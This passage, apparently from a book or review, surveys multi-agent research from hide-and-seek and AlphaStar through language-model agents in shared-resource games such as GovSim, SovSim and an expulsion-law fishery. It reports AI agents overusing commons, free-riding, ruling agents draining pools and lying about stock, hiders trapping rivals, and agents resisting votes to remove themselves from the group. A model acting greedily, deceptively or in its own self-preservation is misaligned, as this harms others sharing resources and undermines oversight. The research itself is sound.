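The walls made the largest difference. A likely reason is that a hider in a room only has to block a doorway, so it needs fewer lucky moves to build a fort that works. In the open, a half-finished fort earns no reward. In two of the versions without walls, the hiders never built forts and ran away with boxes as shields.

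The sequence depended on the scale and method of training as well as on competition. Runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never converged. During training, a second network estimates future reward and can see the whole arena, including what the agents can't see. When Baker and colleagues limited this network to the agents' own view, agents trained on the same computing budget never got past using ramps.

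Competition did direct the agents towards useful objects better than curiosity did. Baker and colleagues trained other agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely seen. When the researchers defined a situation only by the positions of the boxes, these agents moved the boxes a great deal. When the definition included everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes far less, because they had many other ways to find something new. The hide-and-seek agents learned to use the boxes without the researchers having to specify which parts of the environment mattered.

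To find out what general skills the agents had learned, Baker and colleagues trained and tested them on each of five new tasks, and compared them with untrained networks and with agents trained by curiosity.

- In Lock and Return, the agent finds a box, locks it and goes back to where it started.
- In Sequential Lock, it locks four boxes in an order it has to discover.
- In Construction from Blueprint, it places boxes on marked sites.
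- In Object Counting, it watches boxes slide out of view and predicts how many went each way.
- In Shelter Construction, it builds a shelter around a cylinder.

The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and finished slightly higher on the first three tasks, but did slightly worse than the curious agents at counting. On Shelter Construction they reached the same final score as networks trained from scratch but learned a little more slowly, although hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters. On the tasks that involved moving objects, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. Memory did improve, and agents from the sixth stage scored 20 percent better on Lock and Return than agents from the first.

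Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse. The networks could store the locations of objects, but their building skills worked mainly as part of hiding.

### Contests over food

In hide-and-seek, agents compete over whether the hiders are seen. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in three versions of the game that include food, which are closer to the competition for resources in the orchard games.

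In the simplest version, five pellets lie close together in the middle of the arena. Each can give the hiders 1 point per step if the preparation phase is over, every hider is out of sight, and the food is close to the hiders and visible to them. The hiders learned to build their fort around the food. Their consumption dropped as seekers got better at chasing, recovered when hiders began building forts, levelled off when seekers discovered ramps, and rose again when hiders learned to defend against ramps. The agents had no reason to fight over the food itself, because seekers couldn't eat it and the pellets stayed in place.

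The next version has one pellet, which vanishes when a hider reaches it and reappears elsewhere in a central square. To keep eating, three hiders with eight long boxes have to enclose the entire square. They learned this after 15 billion samples of experience when the square was one-sixth as wide as the arena, and after 45 billion when it was one-fifth as wide. When it was one-quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

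This resembles Brown's economic defendability, in which animals defend a resource only if they gain more from holding it than they lose. But the agents may also have found it too hard to learn how to defend the largest square, much as small networks in Gathering struggled to learn to aim. The time needed to learn had already tripled between the two smaller squares. Baker and colleagues did not test whether hiders that already had a large fort would earn more by keeping it.

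In the third version, the food protection game, two seekers try to eat 50 pellets that three hiders try to protect. The pellets are scattered across a central square two-thirds as wide as the arena. Each pellet eaten gives every seeker 3 points, takes 3 points from every hider and is not replaced. The hiders have seven long boxes and the first 100 of the 200 steps to prepare. They cannot move during the last 60 steps, so any protection they build has to work without them.

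After about 70 billion samples, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to fence in as much of the food as possible. Two hiders pushed the seekers while the third followed at a distance. As soon as the seekers were in the corner, the third fetched a box and enclosed them without blocking its partners' way out.

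The hiders probably trapped the seekers instead of enclosing the food because two boxes were enough to shut in both seekers, while the food square was much larger. Its sides were more than two and a half times as long as those of the largest square in the previous version, which hiders had not enclosed even with one more box. Hiders behaved similarly when Baker and colleagues changed a penalty that kept them away from the arena's outer walls. Without the penalty, they learned the trap twice as fast, and one of them stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty lasted the whole episode, they took twice as long and learned to push the seekers from a distance with a long box.

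This result bears on the complaint that agents in Gathering will naturally fire a laser if they have one. The hiders had no built-in way to remove rivals, but they combined pushing, dragging and locking to stop the seekers from competing at all. However, the designers made the seekers helpless for the first hundred steps and made every point for one side a loss for the other. The hiders had no peaceful way to earn as much. They also had no use for the food they kept from the seekers.

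### StarCraft and the value of an economy

StarCraft II is a war game that people play professionally. Two players each pick one of three races, the Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and suit different strategies. A player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather the resources needed for buildings, more units and new technologies. A player who loses every building loses the match.

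Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). A match lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. Players see only the enemy units that their own units can see.

Wealth compounds within a match because players use resources to train workers, who gather more resources. A player who expands early can build a larger army later, but resources spent on workers can't be spent on soldiers, so an early attack may end the game before the larger army exists. AlphaStar's main reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An agent that wins with no resources left gets the same reward as one that wins with a large stockpile, and both start the next match with a few workers. The reward is also not discounted, so a late win is worth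 as much as an early one.

The agents did not learn to manage this economy through competition alone. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it handles them badly, and it is extremely unlikely to find the thousands of correct moves that would make aircraft worthwhile. Vinyals and colleagues therefore began by training networks to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by the top 22 percent of players. Networks trained only by imitation ranked above 84 percent of human players.

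After that, a penalty still kept the agents' choices close to the imitator's, and the main agents sometimes received extra reward for following a strategy sampled from a human game. In a simplified comparison on one map, agents that used all the human data reached a rating of 1,540, while agents that used none reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent.

### The league

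StarCraft strategies can beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The league that Vinyals and colleagues devised counters this by saving frozen copies of agents during training and using them as opponents for later ones. An agent does not meet these copies equally often. The chance that agent A plays the frozen opponent B is

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where x_B is A's current chance of beating B, and the sum runs over all the candidates C. One choice of f is (1 − x)^p, with p above 0, which favours the opponents that A finds hardest. Another is x(1 − x), which favours opponents near A's own level and is useful when the hardest ones are too strong to learn from. The table gives the shares for four invented opponents, with p set to 2.

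| A's chance of winning | Equal shares | Hardest first | Near A's own level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

If A split its games equally among its opponents, it would waste a quarter of them on one it always beats. It could also have a good average result while being unable to beat one rare counter-strategy. Concentrating on the hardest opponents pushes A towards a policy that no one in the league can easily beat.

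The league has three types of agent, all of which play to win. They differ in whom they play, when the system freezes a copy of them, and whether it ever resets them.

*Main agents* are meant to become good all-round players and are never reset. They spend 35 percent of their games on self-play and 50 percent against the league's past players, weighted by difficulty. The remaining 15 percent are against earlier main agents that they can no longer beat and past exploiters.

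*Main exploiters* play only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. If a main exploiter wins less than 20 percent of its games, it plays half of them against older copies of the main agents until it improves. Once it beats all three main agents more than 70 percent of the time, or reaches a time limit, a copy joins the league and the exploiter restarts from the network trained to imitate humans.

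*League exploiters* play against all past players, looking for strategies that no one in the league can handle. Each time a copy of an exploiter joins the league, the exploiter has a 25 percent chance of starting again.

Vinyals and colleagues trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race, twelve agents in all, for 44 days. The league grew to almost 900 players. In the simplified comparison, main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Agents trained only by self-play rated almost as high as agents that also met past players, 1,519 against 1,540, but they forgot more. Their win rate against the past opponent they did worst against averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for agents that also met past players.

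An exploiter behaves more ruthlessly than a main agent in that it will use a trick that works on one opponent and fails against all others. This difference comes from the choice of opponents and the resets, with no change in the reward for winning.

### How well AlphaStar played

Vinyals and colleagues entered the agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, with limits on how fast they could act. The final version of AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and placed above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. In *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind called it the first AI to reach the top league of a major esport without restrictions on the game.

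In the final test, AlphaStar played 30 games with each race and won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment, and the games used four of the seven maps then in rotation. Each opponent played an anonymous account once or a few times, so the ratings do not measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who studied its habits and played it repeatedly, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge.

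In a side experiment, Vinyals and colleagues let agents act faster than the limit, and surprisingly the agents ended up weaker. The researchers suggest that the fast agents focused on refining small manoeuvres and learned fewer strategies. An advantage that wins fights immediately can therefore slow an arms race in strategy.

### Why human innovations accumulate

Baker and colleagues expect no more than six stages from hide-and-seek in its current form, because the arena allows only a limited number of strategies. Human competition has gone on producing new strategies for much longer. Leibo and colleagues argue that competition alone cannot explain this, since other animals also compete. They point to the unusually long cultural memory of humans, which lets people build on earlier solutions and avoid cycling through the same ones. A larger population protects this memory, because a skill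 is less likely to be lost when one master craftsman dies.

The frozen players of the StarCraft league serve this function more narrowly, because they stop agents from forgetting how to beat old strategies but teach nothing directly. In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents something closer to a written culture by having pretrained AI models play hide-and-seek from camera images and keep written records. After each round, every agent wrote a playbook of what it had tried, seen and doubted, and new agents read the earlier playbooks before they played. The agents were building shelters by round 4 and using ramps to get into them by round 10.

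Baker's agents needed about 25 million and 100 million episodes for the same two steps, but these figures do not measure relative efficiency. The self-play agents began with random networks, while the pretrained models already had general knowledge of how walls and ramps work. The comparison does show that an agent's tactics are poor evidence of how it learned them. An agent that blocks a door may have learned this by competing with a rival, or may have drawn on human knowledge about doors.

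### Skill and desire

Leibo and colleagues cite Nicholas Humphrey's 1976 theory that human intelligence evolved mainly because people needed to manipulate others to climb a dominance hierarchy. In his account, cleverer companions were harder to manipulate, which favoured still more cleverness, until brains could grow no larger. The theory takes the desire for rank as given and uses it to explain intelligence. In the hide-and-seek and StarCraft experiments, likewise, the designers fixed a goal at the start and competition produced skill at reaching it.

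Some of those skills would suggest a desire for power in a person. The hiders locked up tools they did not need to keep others from using them, and in the food protection game they imprisoned their rivals. AlphaStar built economies in order to destroy its opponents' bases. But the reward accounts for all of this, and neither study tested whether the agents wanted anything beyond it. For four of the five transfer tasks, Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek agents with a new reward. For Object Counting, they froze the agent's policy and trained only an added classifier to predict the counts. These tests measured ability, so they could not reveal a remaining desire to hoard. Baker and colleagues also tested trained agents with extra hiders, ramps and boxes, without retraining them. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, but their goal was still to hide from seekers, just as AlphaStar's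 goal in games against people was the same as in training.

Both games also lack bystanders who can join forces against a bully, which is a check on aggression among humans. Leibo and colleagues describe the theory of self-domestication, in which people in small societies together punished their most violent members, often by killing them, and so gradually selected for tolerance. A StarCraft match has only two players, and in hide-and-seek every agent is on one of two teams, so an agent that disables its opponents has no one else to face.

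One test for desire would be to stop training the hide-and-seek agents and put the hiders in an arena without seekers. If they still locked every box, the behaviour would have continued after it stopped being useful, but habit would explain that as well as desire would. StarCraft allows a clearer test. A player who is far ahead can end the match at once or keep expanding for several minutes. Both choices lead to the same reward, apart from a small risk that the opponent recovers during the delay. An agent that regularly chose to grow larger before finishing would have a preference that the reward does not explain. That preference could still have come from the human players whom AlphaStar first learned to imitate. To rule that out, the researchers would need agents trained without human games, and in StarCraft those agents barely learned to play.

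## Language-model agents sharing a renewable resource

The agents in hide-and-seek and StarCraft learned to compete by playing. Developers train a language model such as GPT-4 before the game begins, first to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to follow instructions. Researchers can put the model into a game by describing the rules in a prompt. Piatti, Jin and colleagues did this with a shared fishery in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), and later researchers have repeated and extended their simulation, GovSim.

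Piatti and colleagues tested existing models without changing their weights (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts), so scarcity did not train these agents. In the orchard games, by contrast, a shortage of apples changed which moves earned reward, and over thousands of episodes this changed the networks. From one month to the next, a language-model agent keeps only its written memories, which the program adds to its next prompt. If it overfishes, the cause is its earlier training, its instructions or its reading of the situation.

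### Five fishermen and a lake

Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately and simultaneously decide how much to catch. If they ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time. It then announces every catch, and the agents discuss the month in a group chat. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most twelve months.

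The prompt given to each agent contains these rules, a price of $1,000 per ton of fish, and the statement that every fisherman wants to optimise his income in the long run. Piatti and colleagues worded it to avoid nudging the models towards either greed or cooperation, and it does not mention beating the others or saving the lake. Two other scenarios, one with sheep on a pasture and one with factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

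The group can take f tons without shrinking next month's stock, where h is the current stock and

f = max { x : 2(h − x) ≥ h }

This comes to half the stock, so a full lake supports 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent. Small excesses add up quickly:

| Each agent tries to catch | Stock at the start of each month | Lake is empty after | Total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100, 100, 100, … | never | 120 tons in a year |
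| 11 tons | 100, 90, 70, 30 | month 4 | 39 tons |
| 12 tons | 100, 80, 40 | month 3 | 32 tons |
| 20 tons | 100 | month 1 | 20 tons |

Whether an agent gains by cheating depends on what the others do next. If one agent takes 12 tons while the other four take 10 each, the lake refills only to 96 tons instead of 100. If everyone then takes a tenth of the stock each month, the cheater gets 9.6 tons instead of 10 for the remaining eleven months, losing 4.4 tons after gaining 2. If the group instead restores the lake by catching 9.2 tons each for one month, the cheater loses only 0.8 tons and ends up 1.2 tons ahead, while each of the others ends up 0.8 tons behind.

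### Most models emptied the lake

Piatti and colleagues report testing fifteen models but list sixteen. Each model played each of the three scenarios five times, for a total of fifteen runs. The table covers the thirteen models in their main comparison and leaves out three versions of the older Llama 2.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months | Average total per agent (most possible: 120) |
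|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

Most of the failing groups used up the resource in the first month. The models did better with the fish than with the sheep or the factories, possibly because the fishery has only one quantity to track.

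Adding one selfish agent easily disrupted even the best groups. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents play for three months, then added a fifth whose prompt told it to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, and the average total catch fell from 66.0 to 34.8 tons. Equality, measured almost as in the orchard games but out of 100, fell from 94.4 to 71.7. The newcomer's absence in the first three months would alone lower equality by only about 4 points, so most of the drop reflects unequal catches. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch on arrival, then cut back after the others talked to it.

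Communication reduced overuse, as it did for the human groups in the laboratory commons. Without chat, the four most successful models overused the resource by 22 percent (Piatti and colleagues give 21 percent in their introduction). More than half of the messages were negotiation, and about 1 percent were excuses or punishments.

Piatti and colleagues got the largest improvement by adding a one-sentence statement to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, a number the researchers supplied. The statement applies what moral philosophers call universalization, which means judging an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it. On average, groups lasted 4 months longer and each agent collected 29 more units.

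### Short-sighted, greedy or afraid

Piatti and colleagues suggest that most groups failed because the models could not work out the long-term effects of taking too much. Greed, the obvious alternative explanation, fits the first-month collapses badly on its own. An agent that understood the rules and wanted only its own income would see that emptying the lake brings 20 tons and sustaining it brings 120. It would have reason to overfish only if it expected the others to do so. In social-dilemma terms, this motive is fear, and the selfishly trained agents in the rebuilt orchard of *SocialJax* also faced fear without greed.

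To support their diagnosis, Piatti and colleagues gave the models four sets of 150 test problems and compared the scores with how long each model's groups had lasted. Groups lasted longer when their model was better at calculating the sustainable catch. This skill accounted for 76 to 82 percent of the variation in survival time, depending on whether the problem stated that everyone would catch the same amount. The strongest predictor, at 92 percent, was how often a model chose a sustainable catch when it decided alone, but this test is nearly the same task as the game and measures a choice as much as an ability. No model made the sustainable choice more than 30 percent of the time. Larger models also tend to be better at most skills, including arithmetic and negotiation, so a correlation across models cannot show which skill helped the groups last longer.

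The added sentence is more informative, though less about morality than its name suggests, because it contains the number the agents need. An agent that is bad at arithmetic can read the limit from it, and an agent that fears the others will take too much can expect them to follow the same figure. It gives a greedy agent no reason to hold back for the others' sake. The improvement is therefore evidence against greed as the cause of overuse, but it doesn't show whether the problem was poor calculation or poor coordination.

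Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse*", repeated the fishery with three runs per model, and added newer models. These are the average months each group lasted:

| Model | Original prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 2 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
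| Llama 2 (7B and 13B) | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4o's perfect score is consistent with the 53.3 percent reported by Piatti and colleagues, which also covers the two harder scenarios. With the original prompt, GPT-4o kept the fish stock from collapsing but caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons per agent. Adding the sentence raised the catch to 116 tons. This suggests that the sentence worked by giving the agents information about the limit, since an appeal to conscience should not make an already cautious agent catch more.

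Curvo and colleagues also note that agents choose their first catch before they talk. A group that guesses badly in the first month never gets the chance to agree on a better catch, which may explain why so many models failed completely instead of gradually.

The most puzzling result from Curvo and colleagues comes from a version of the game in which rubbish piles up in a shared house and each agent has to spend effort to remove it. They describe this game as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet of the eight models that had emptied the lake and also played this version, five (GPT-4o-mini, both Llama 3 models, one of the Llama 2 models and a small Qwen model) kept the house livable for twelve months in every run. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Careless answers may also do less damage here, because an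 agent that removes too much rubbish wastes effort but does not endanger the house. Some groups discussed taking turns, as people do with household chores, which never came up at the lake. A model that can manage the rubbish but not the fish does not have a fixed level of foresight or greed.

### Mixed company

Curvo and colleagues then mixed models within a group. GPT-4o-mini agents typically took too much in the first month. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent explained that it had caught 20 tons to get ahead, then agreed to 10 tons after a DeepSeek-V3 partner pointed out the danger. Groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents lasted all twelve months in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three lasted that long, and with three or four, the fish were usually gone in the first month.

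Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent also failed, after 3.7 months on average, although groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents did perfectly. One possible reason is that the agents kept to their usual limit after the stock had shrunk. If four agents catch 10 tons each in the first month and the fifth catches 20, the remaining 40 tons double to 80. The safe catch is then 8 tons each, and a group that agrees on the usual 10 has 60 tons in the third month, 20 in the fourth and then none. The DeepSeek-V3 agents cut their catches below the usual limit when the lake needed it. To preserve a commons after someone has overused it, a group needs a rule that is fair and also changes with the stock.

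### When reasoning leads to free-riding

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested models built to reason at length before answering in a public goods game, where players contribute to a shared pot that the experimenters increase and divide equally, and can pay to punish one another. According to Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), these reasoning models avoided paying for punishment and free-rode more often than other models, which lowered both their own earnings and the group's. If models failed because they could not think ahead, the reasoning models should have done better. Their behaviour agrees with the calculated greed reported earlier in mixed groups of reasoning and ordinary models.

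In a public goods game, a contributor normally gets back less than it puts in, so a model that calculates the return on its own contribution will find that it earns more in that round by keeping the money. In the fishery, the same calculation over a full year favours restraint. More reasoning can therefore help agents cooperate when they overfish because of arithmetic mistakes, but it can make them less cooperative when the incentive is to keep the money.

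### Turning up the scarcity

GovSim always starts with a full lake, so it cannot show the effect of scarcity. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varied scarcity while keeping the prompt the same, as Leibo and colleagues varied the apple supply in Gathering. Four copies of one model act as households with solar power. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so together they are 11 kWh short every round. They can cover the gap by drawing on a shared reserve, using less or buying from the grid.

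The reserve holds up to K = 60 kWh and begins half full. It refills by rS(1 − S/K) per round, where S is the amount stored and r sets the speed. Refilling is fastest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4 per round. With r at 0.917 this peak is 13.75 kWh, more than the households need, and with r at 0.611 it is 9.17 kWh, less than they need. The agents cannot talk to one another or see one another's withdrawals. Each agent receives a prompt with the goal of keeping its own electricity running for as long as the simulation lasts and a warning that heavy use can reduce the reserve for everyone.

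Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs per condition. They measured the reserve's average shortfall below half full, on a scale from 0 (never below half) to 1 (always empty).

| Peak refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
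| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

At the lowest refill rate, the agents practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. They did not have to, since the gap between 11 and 9.17 kWh is less than half a kWh per household, ignoring wear on the battery. The households also harmed themselves, since they bought more than 90 percent of their grid power in the second half of the 24 rounds, after they had run the reserve down.

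To see whether self-interest explains this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely selfish households would do at different discount factors. At 0.95 per round, they preserved the reserve, but at 0.90 they drained it, much as the models did. An outcome 24 rounds away keeps about 29% of its value at 0.95 and 8% at 0.90. In Gathering, by contrast, a higher discount factor made agents more aggressive.

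The comparison does not show that the models contain a discount factor. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve refills and failed coordination could each produce the same result, and that their experiment cannot distinguish between these causes. Asking the models to reason more before they acted reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no clear difference to the other two models.

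### A king among the fishermen

The agents discussed so far all had equal power. Borah's simulation, SovSim, instead lets one of four agents move last. The agents share a pool of 120 dollars, and each can take up to 30 dollars per round. The money left after each round doubles, up to a maximum of 120 dollars, and the game lasts at most twelve rounds. In one version, the last agent is a "boss" that sees what the other three took before it chooses. In another, it is a "king" that can also take everything left in the pool. In a third, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

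The payoffs differ from GovSim's in a way that makes restraint easier. An agent that takes z when an amount L remains earns

z/3 + L/4

so money left in the pool pays every agent at once. Taking 3 dollars brings an agent 1 and costs it 0.75, while each of the other three loses 0.75 as well. This is still a dilemma, but a mild one, and with equal power even GPT-4o-mini, which had failed at the lake, sustained the pool in all five runs.

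The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds, for the six models that Borah reports in most detail.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

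Borah also ran DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok-4.1, Mistral-Large-3, Gemini-3.1-Flash and Gemma-3-27B. Across all eleven models, the more the powerful agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed (a correlation of −0.86). Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 came out more than a year after GPT-4o, yet when it was king, the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average. Only GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash sustained the pool under a king in every run.

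Kings that emptied the pool before the last round also earned less than they could have. Suppose the three subjects take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that takes all of it earns $25 once and ends the game. A king that takes $15 earns $5 + $60/4 = $20 in that round, and $240 over twelve rounds if this continues. Taking everything earns more only in the last round. In the successful runs that Borah shows, the kings running on GPT-4o and o3 roughly followed this pattern, taking little at first and a large share at the end.

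Ignorance of the rules is a poor explanation here. When Borah tested six models on separate questions, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, although it ruined the pool within a round or two as king. All six models chose the more profitable long-term plan in more than 90 percent of cases. These results weaken GovSim's foresight explanation, at least for the models tested, because a model can answer planning questions correctly and still fail to plan when it plays.

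The labels "boss" and "king" could also have suggested how to behave, since the models' training data includes a great deal of text about kings. Borah defined power through the order of moves and the limits on taking, and gave the agents no names, ages or personalities, but the models still received their roles as text. In samples of the models' reasoning, human annotators found more concern for others among subjects than among rulers.

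### Copying whoever earns most

The evolutionary account of ambition requires winners to leave more descendants. That doesn't happen in any of the simulations above, but Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, came closer by letting users copy one another's successful AI assistants. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They gave each model either a collective instruction, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", or a selfish one, with words such as "opportunistic". The model described a strategy in ordinary language, then wrote it as a program. Because the programs played the games, the groups could be far larger than if a model had to answer at every move.

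The experiments used three games. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 is doubled and split among the group, so a contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, everyone gains 2 if at least half the group contributes. In the commons game, each player harvests either with restraint or intensively, and the stock regrows from what is left.

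In a larger group, a selfish player bears less of the damage it does to a shared resource. Suppose four players share a full stock of 16 units, and each takes 2 units when restrained or 4 when harvesting intensively. If one player switches from restrained to intensive harvesting, the stock regrows to only 13.5 units. With 64 players and a stock of 256, switching still gains the player 2 extra units, but the stock regrows to about 254.

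Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users. In each generation, every user's assistant played four games in random groups, and each user then compared results with one other user picked at random. User i copied user j's choice of model and instruction with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(πⱼ − πᵢ))

where πᵢ and πⱼ are their earnings on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with equal earnings copied each other half the time, and a user who was 0.5 behind copied the better one about 62 percent of the time. Small random changes kept every option in play. After 2,000 generations, the population looked like this:

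| Game | Group size | Users with a collective instruction | Group welfare (0 worst, 100 best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65 |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57 |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23 |
| Commons | 4 | 56% | 91 |
| Commons | 64 | 19% | 15 |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games. In small groups, some collective-minded assistants end up together by chance, earn more than everyone else and attract imitators. Similarly, sorting cooperative agents into the same groups favoured cooperative motives in the Cleanup and Harvest games. GPT-5.4 Mini with a selfish instruction dominated the large public goods and collective risk games, while Claude Haiku 4.5 with a selfish instruction was the most common choice in the large commons.

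The users are simulated, the assistants cannot talk, and each assistant sees only how many others cooperated in the last round, so people with reputations to protect might do better. Willis and colleagues also found that the outcome depends on how strongly earnings affect copying, though larger groups did worse in every setting they tried. Selection acted on combinations of a model's name and an attitude. It made selfish instructions more common but did not change how selfish the models that received them were.

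### Laws that expel a member

In GovSim, agents can control a greedy member only by talking to it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the five fishermen write binding laws. An agent proposes a law as a short program, which can limit catches, move savings or remove someone from the group. A checker tests the law on a copy of the game and shows voters a preview of its effects before a majority vote decides whether it passes. Each agent also needs 7 tons a month and leaves the game for good if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings.

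Rehm tested eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, two versions of Qwen 3.5, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Large 3. Without laws and with a full lake, at least one agent survived to the twelfth month in 72.5 percent of runs. This suggests that newer models, including small ones, manage a full lake better than most 2024 models did, although Rehm's game is somewhat different because agents need to eat. Nobody starved in 52.5 percent of the runs, and allowing laws raised this to 75.0 percent. That gain could be due to chance, because it is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons.

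In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it holds 56 tons, which supports a catch of 28 tons a month. Five agents need 35 tons, so unless the group has saved enough, it cannot support more than four. Only 2.5 percent of groups with laws avoided starvation, and no group without laws did.

The agents saw a solution, expelling members, but almost always rejected it. Across the three versions, 16.9 percent of the proposed laws would have expelled a member whom the preview named, and only 1.6 percent of those passed. Some of these rejections may have been sensible, because 91 of the 118 such bills in the harshest version would have removed two or more members, often including the bill's own author, even though a full lake could have fed four.

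Rehm then gave the models one expulsion law in two forms. When the law took effect at once and the preview named the victim, 8 percent of votes were in favour. When the removal waited for a future shortage, so that the preview showed nobody leaving, 55 percent of votes were in favour. Two-thirds of those who voted on the delayed version mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, and showing voters the program itself did not close the gap, so the difference was not simply due to voters overlooking the removal. Agents were also more reluctant to approve their own removal than a partner's when they knew who would be removed. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own bills 85 percent of the time when the preview named someone else, and 3 percent when it named the bill's author.

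In the harshest version, two changes each raised the share of runs without starvation to 27.5 percent. The first let the models reason at length, which led them to propose and pass more expulsions. The second gave the agents a starting fund of 100 tons that they could share out by law. This made expulsion almost unnecessary, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. When one agent could pass laws alone, every proposed expulsion passed, but only 15 percent of the groups avoided starvation.

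The self-interest agents showed in these votes depended heavily on wording. In the harshest version, with nothing added to the ballot, agents accepted their own removal 34 percent of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, and adding one about acting in their own interest lowered it to 2.5 percent. The models and the lake were the same in every case. One line in a prompt should not create or remove a settled desire to stay in the group or come out ahead of it, so these votes are weak evidence of a motive that would outlast the task.

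## Language-model agents placed in a fight for survival

Rehm's fishermen seldom voted to expel a member, even when the lake could not feed them all. In other simulations, an agent can kill or rob a neighbour without the others' approval. It can also starve, or its rivals can overload a service it needs. Like GovSim, these simulations do not change the models' weights.

### Two agents and no food

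Sugarscape is a 1996 computer model by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell in which simple programs roam a grid and gather the sugar they need to stay alive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) replaced the programs with language models. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 from a food source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or attack a neighbour, which kills the neighbour and gives the attacker its energy. The prompt lists these rules but sets no goal, not even staying alive. Each agent remembers only what it wrote down in the last three steps.

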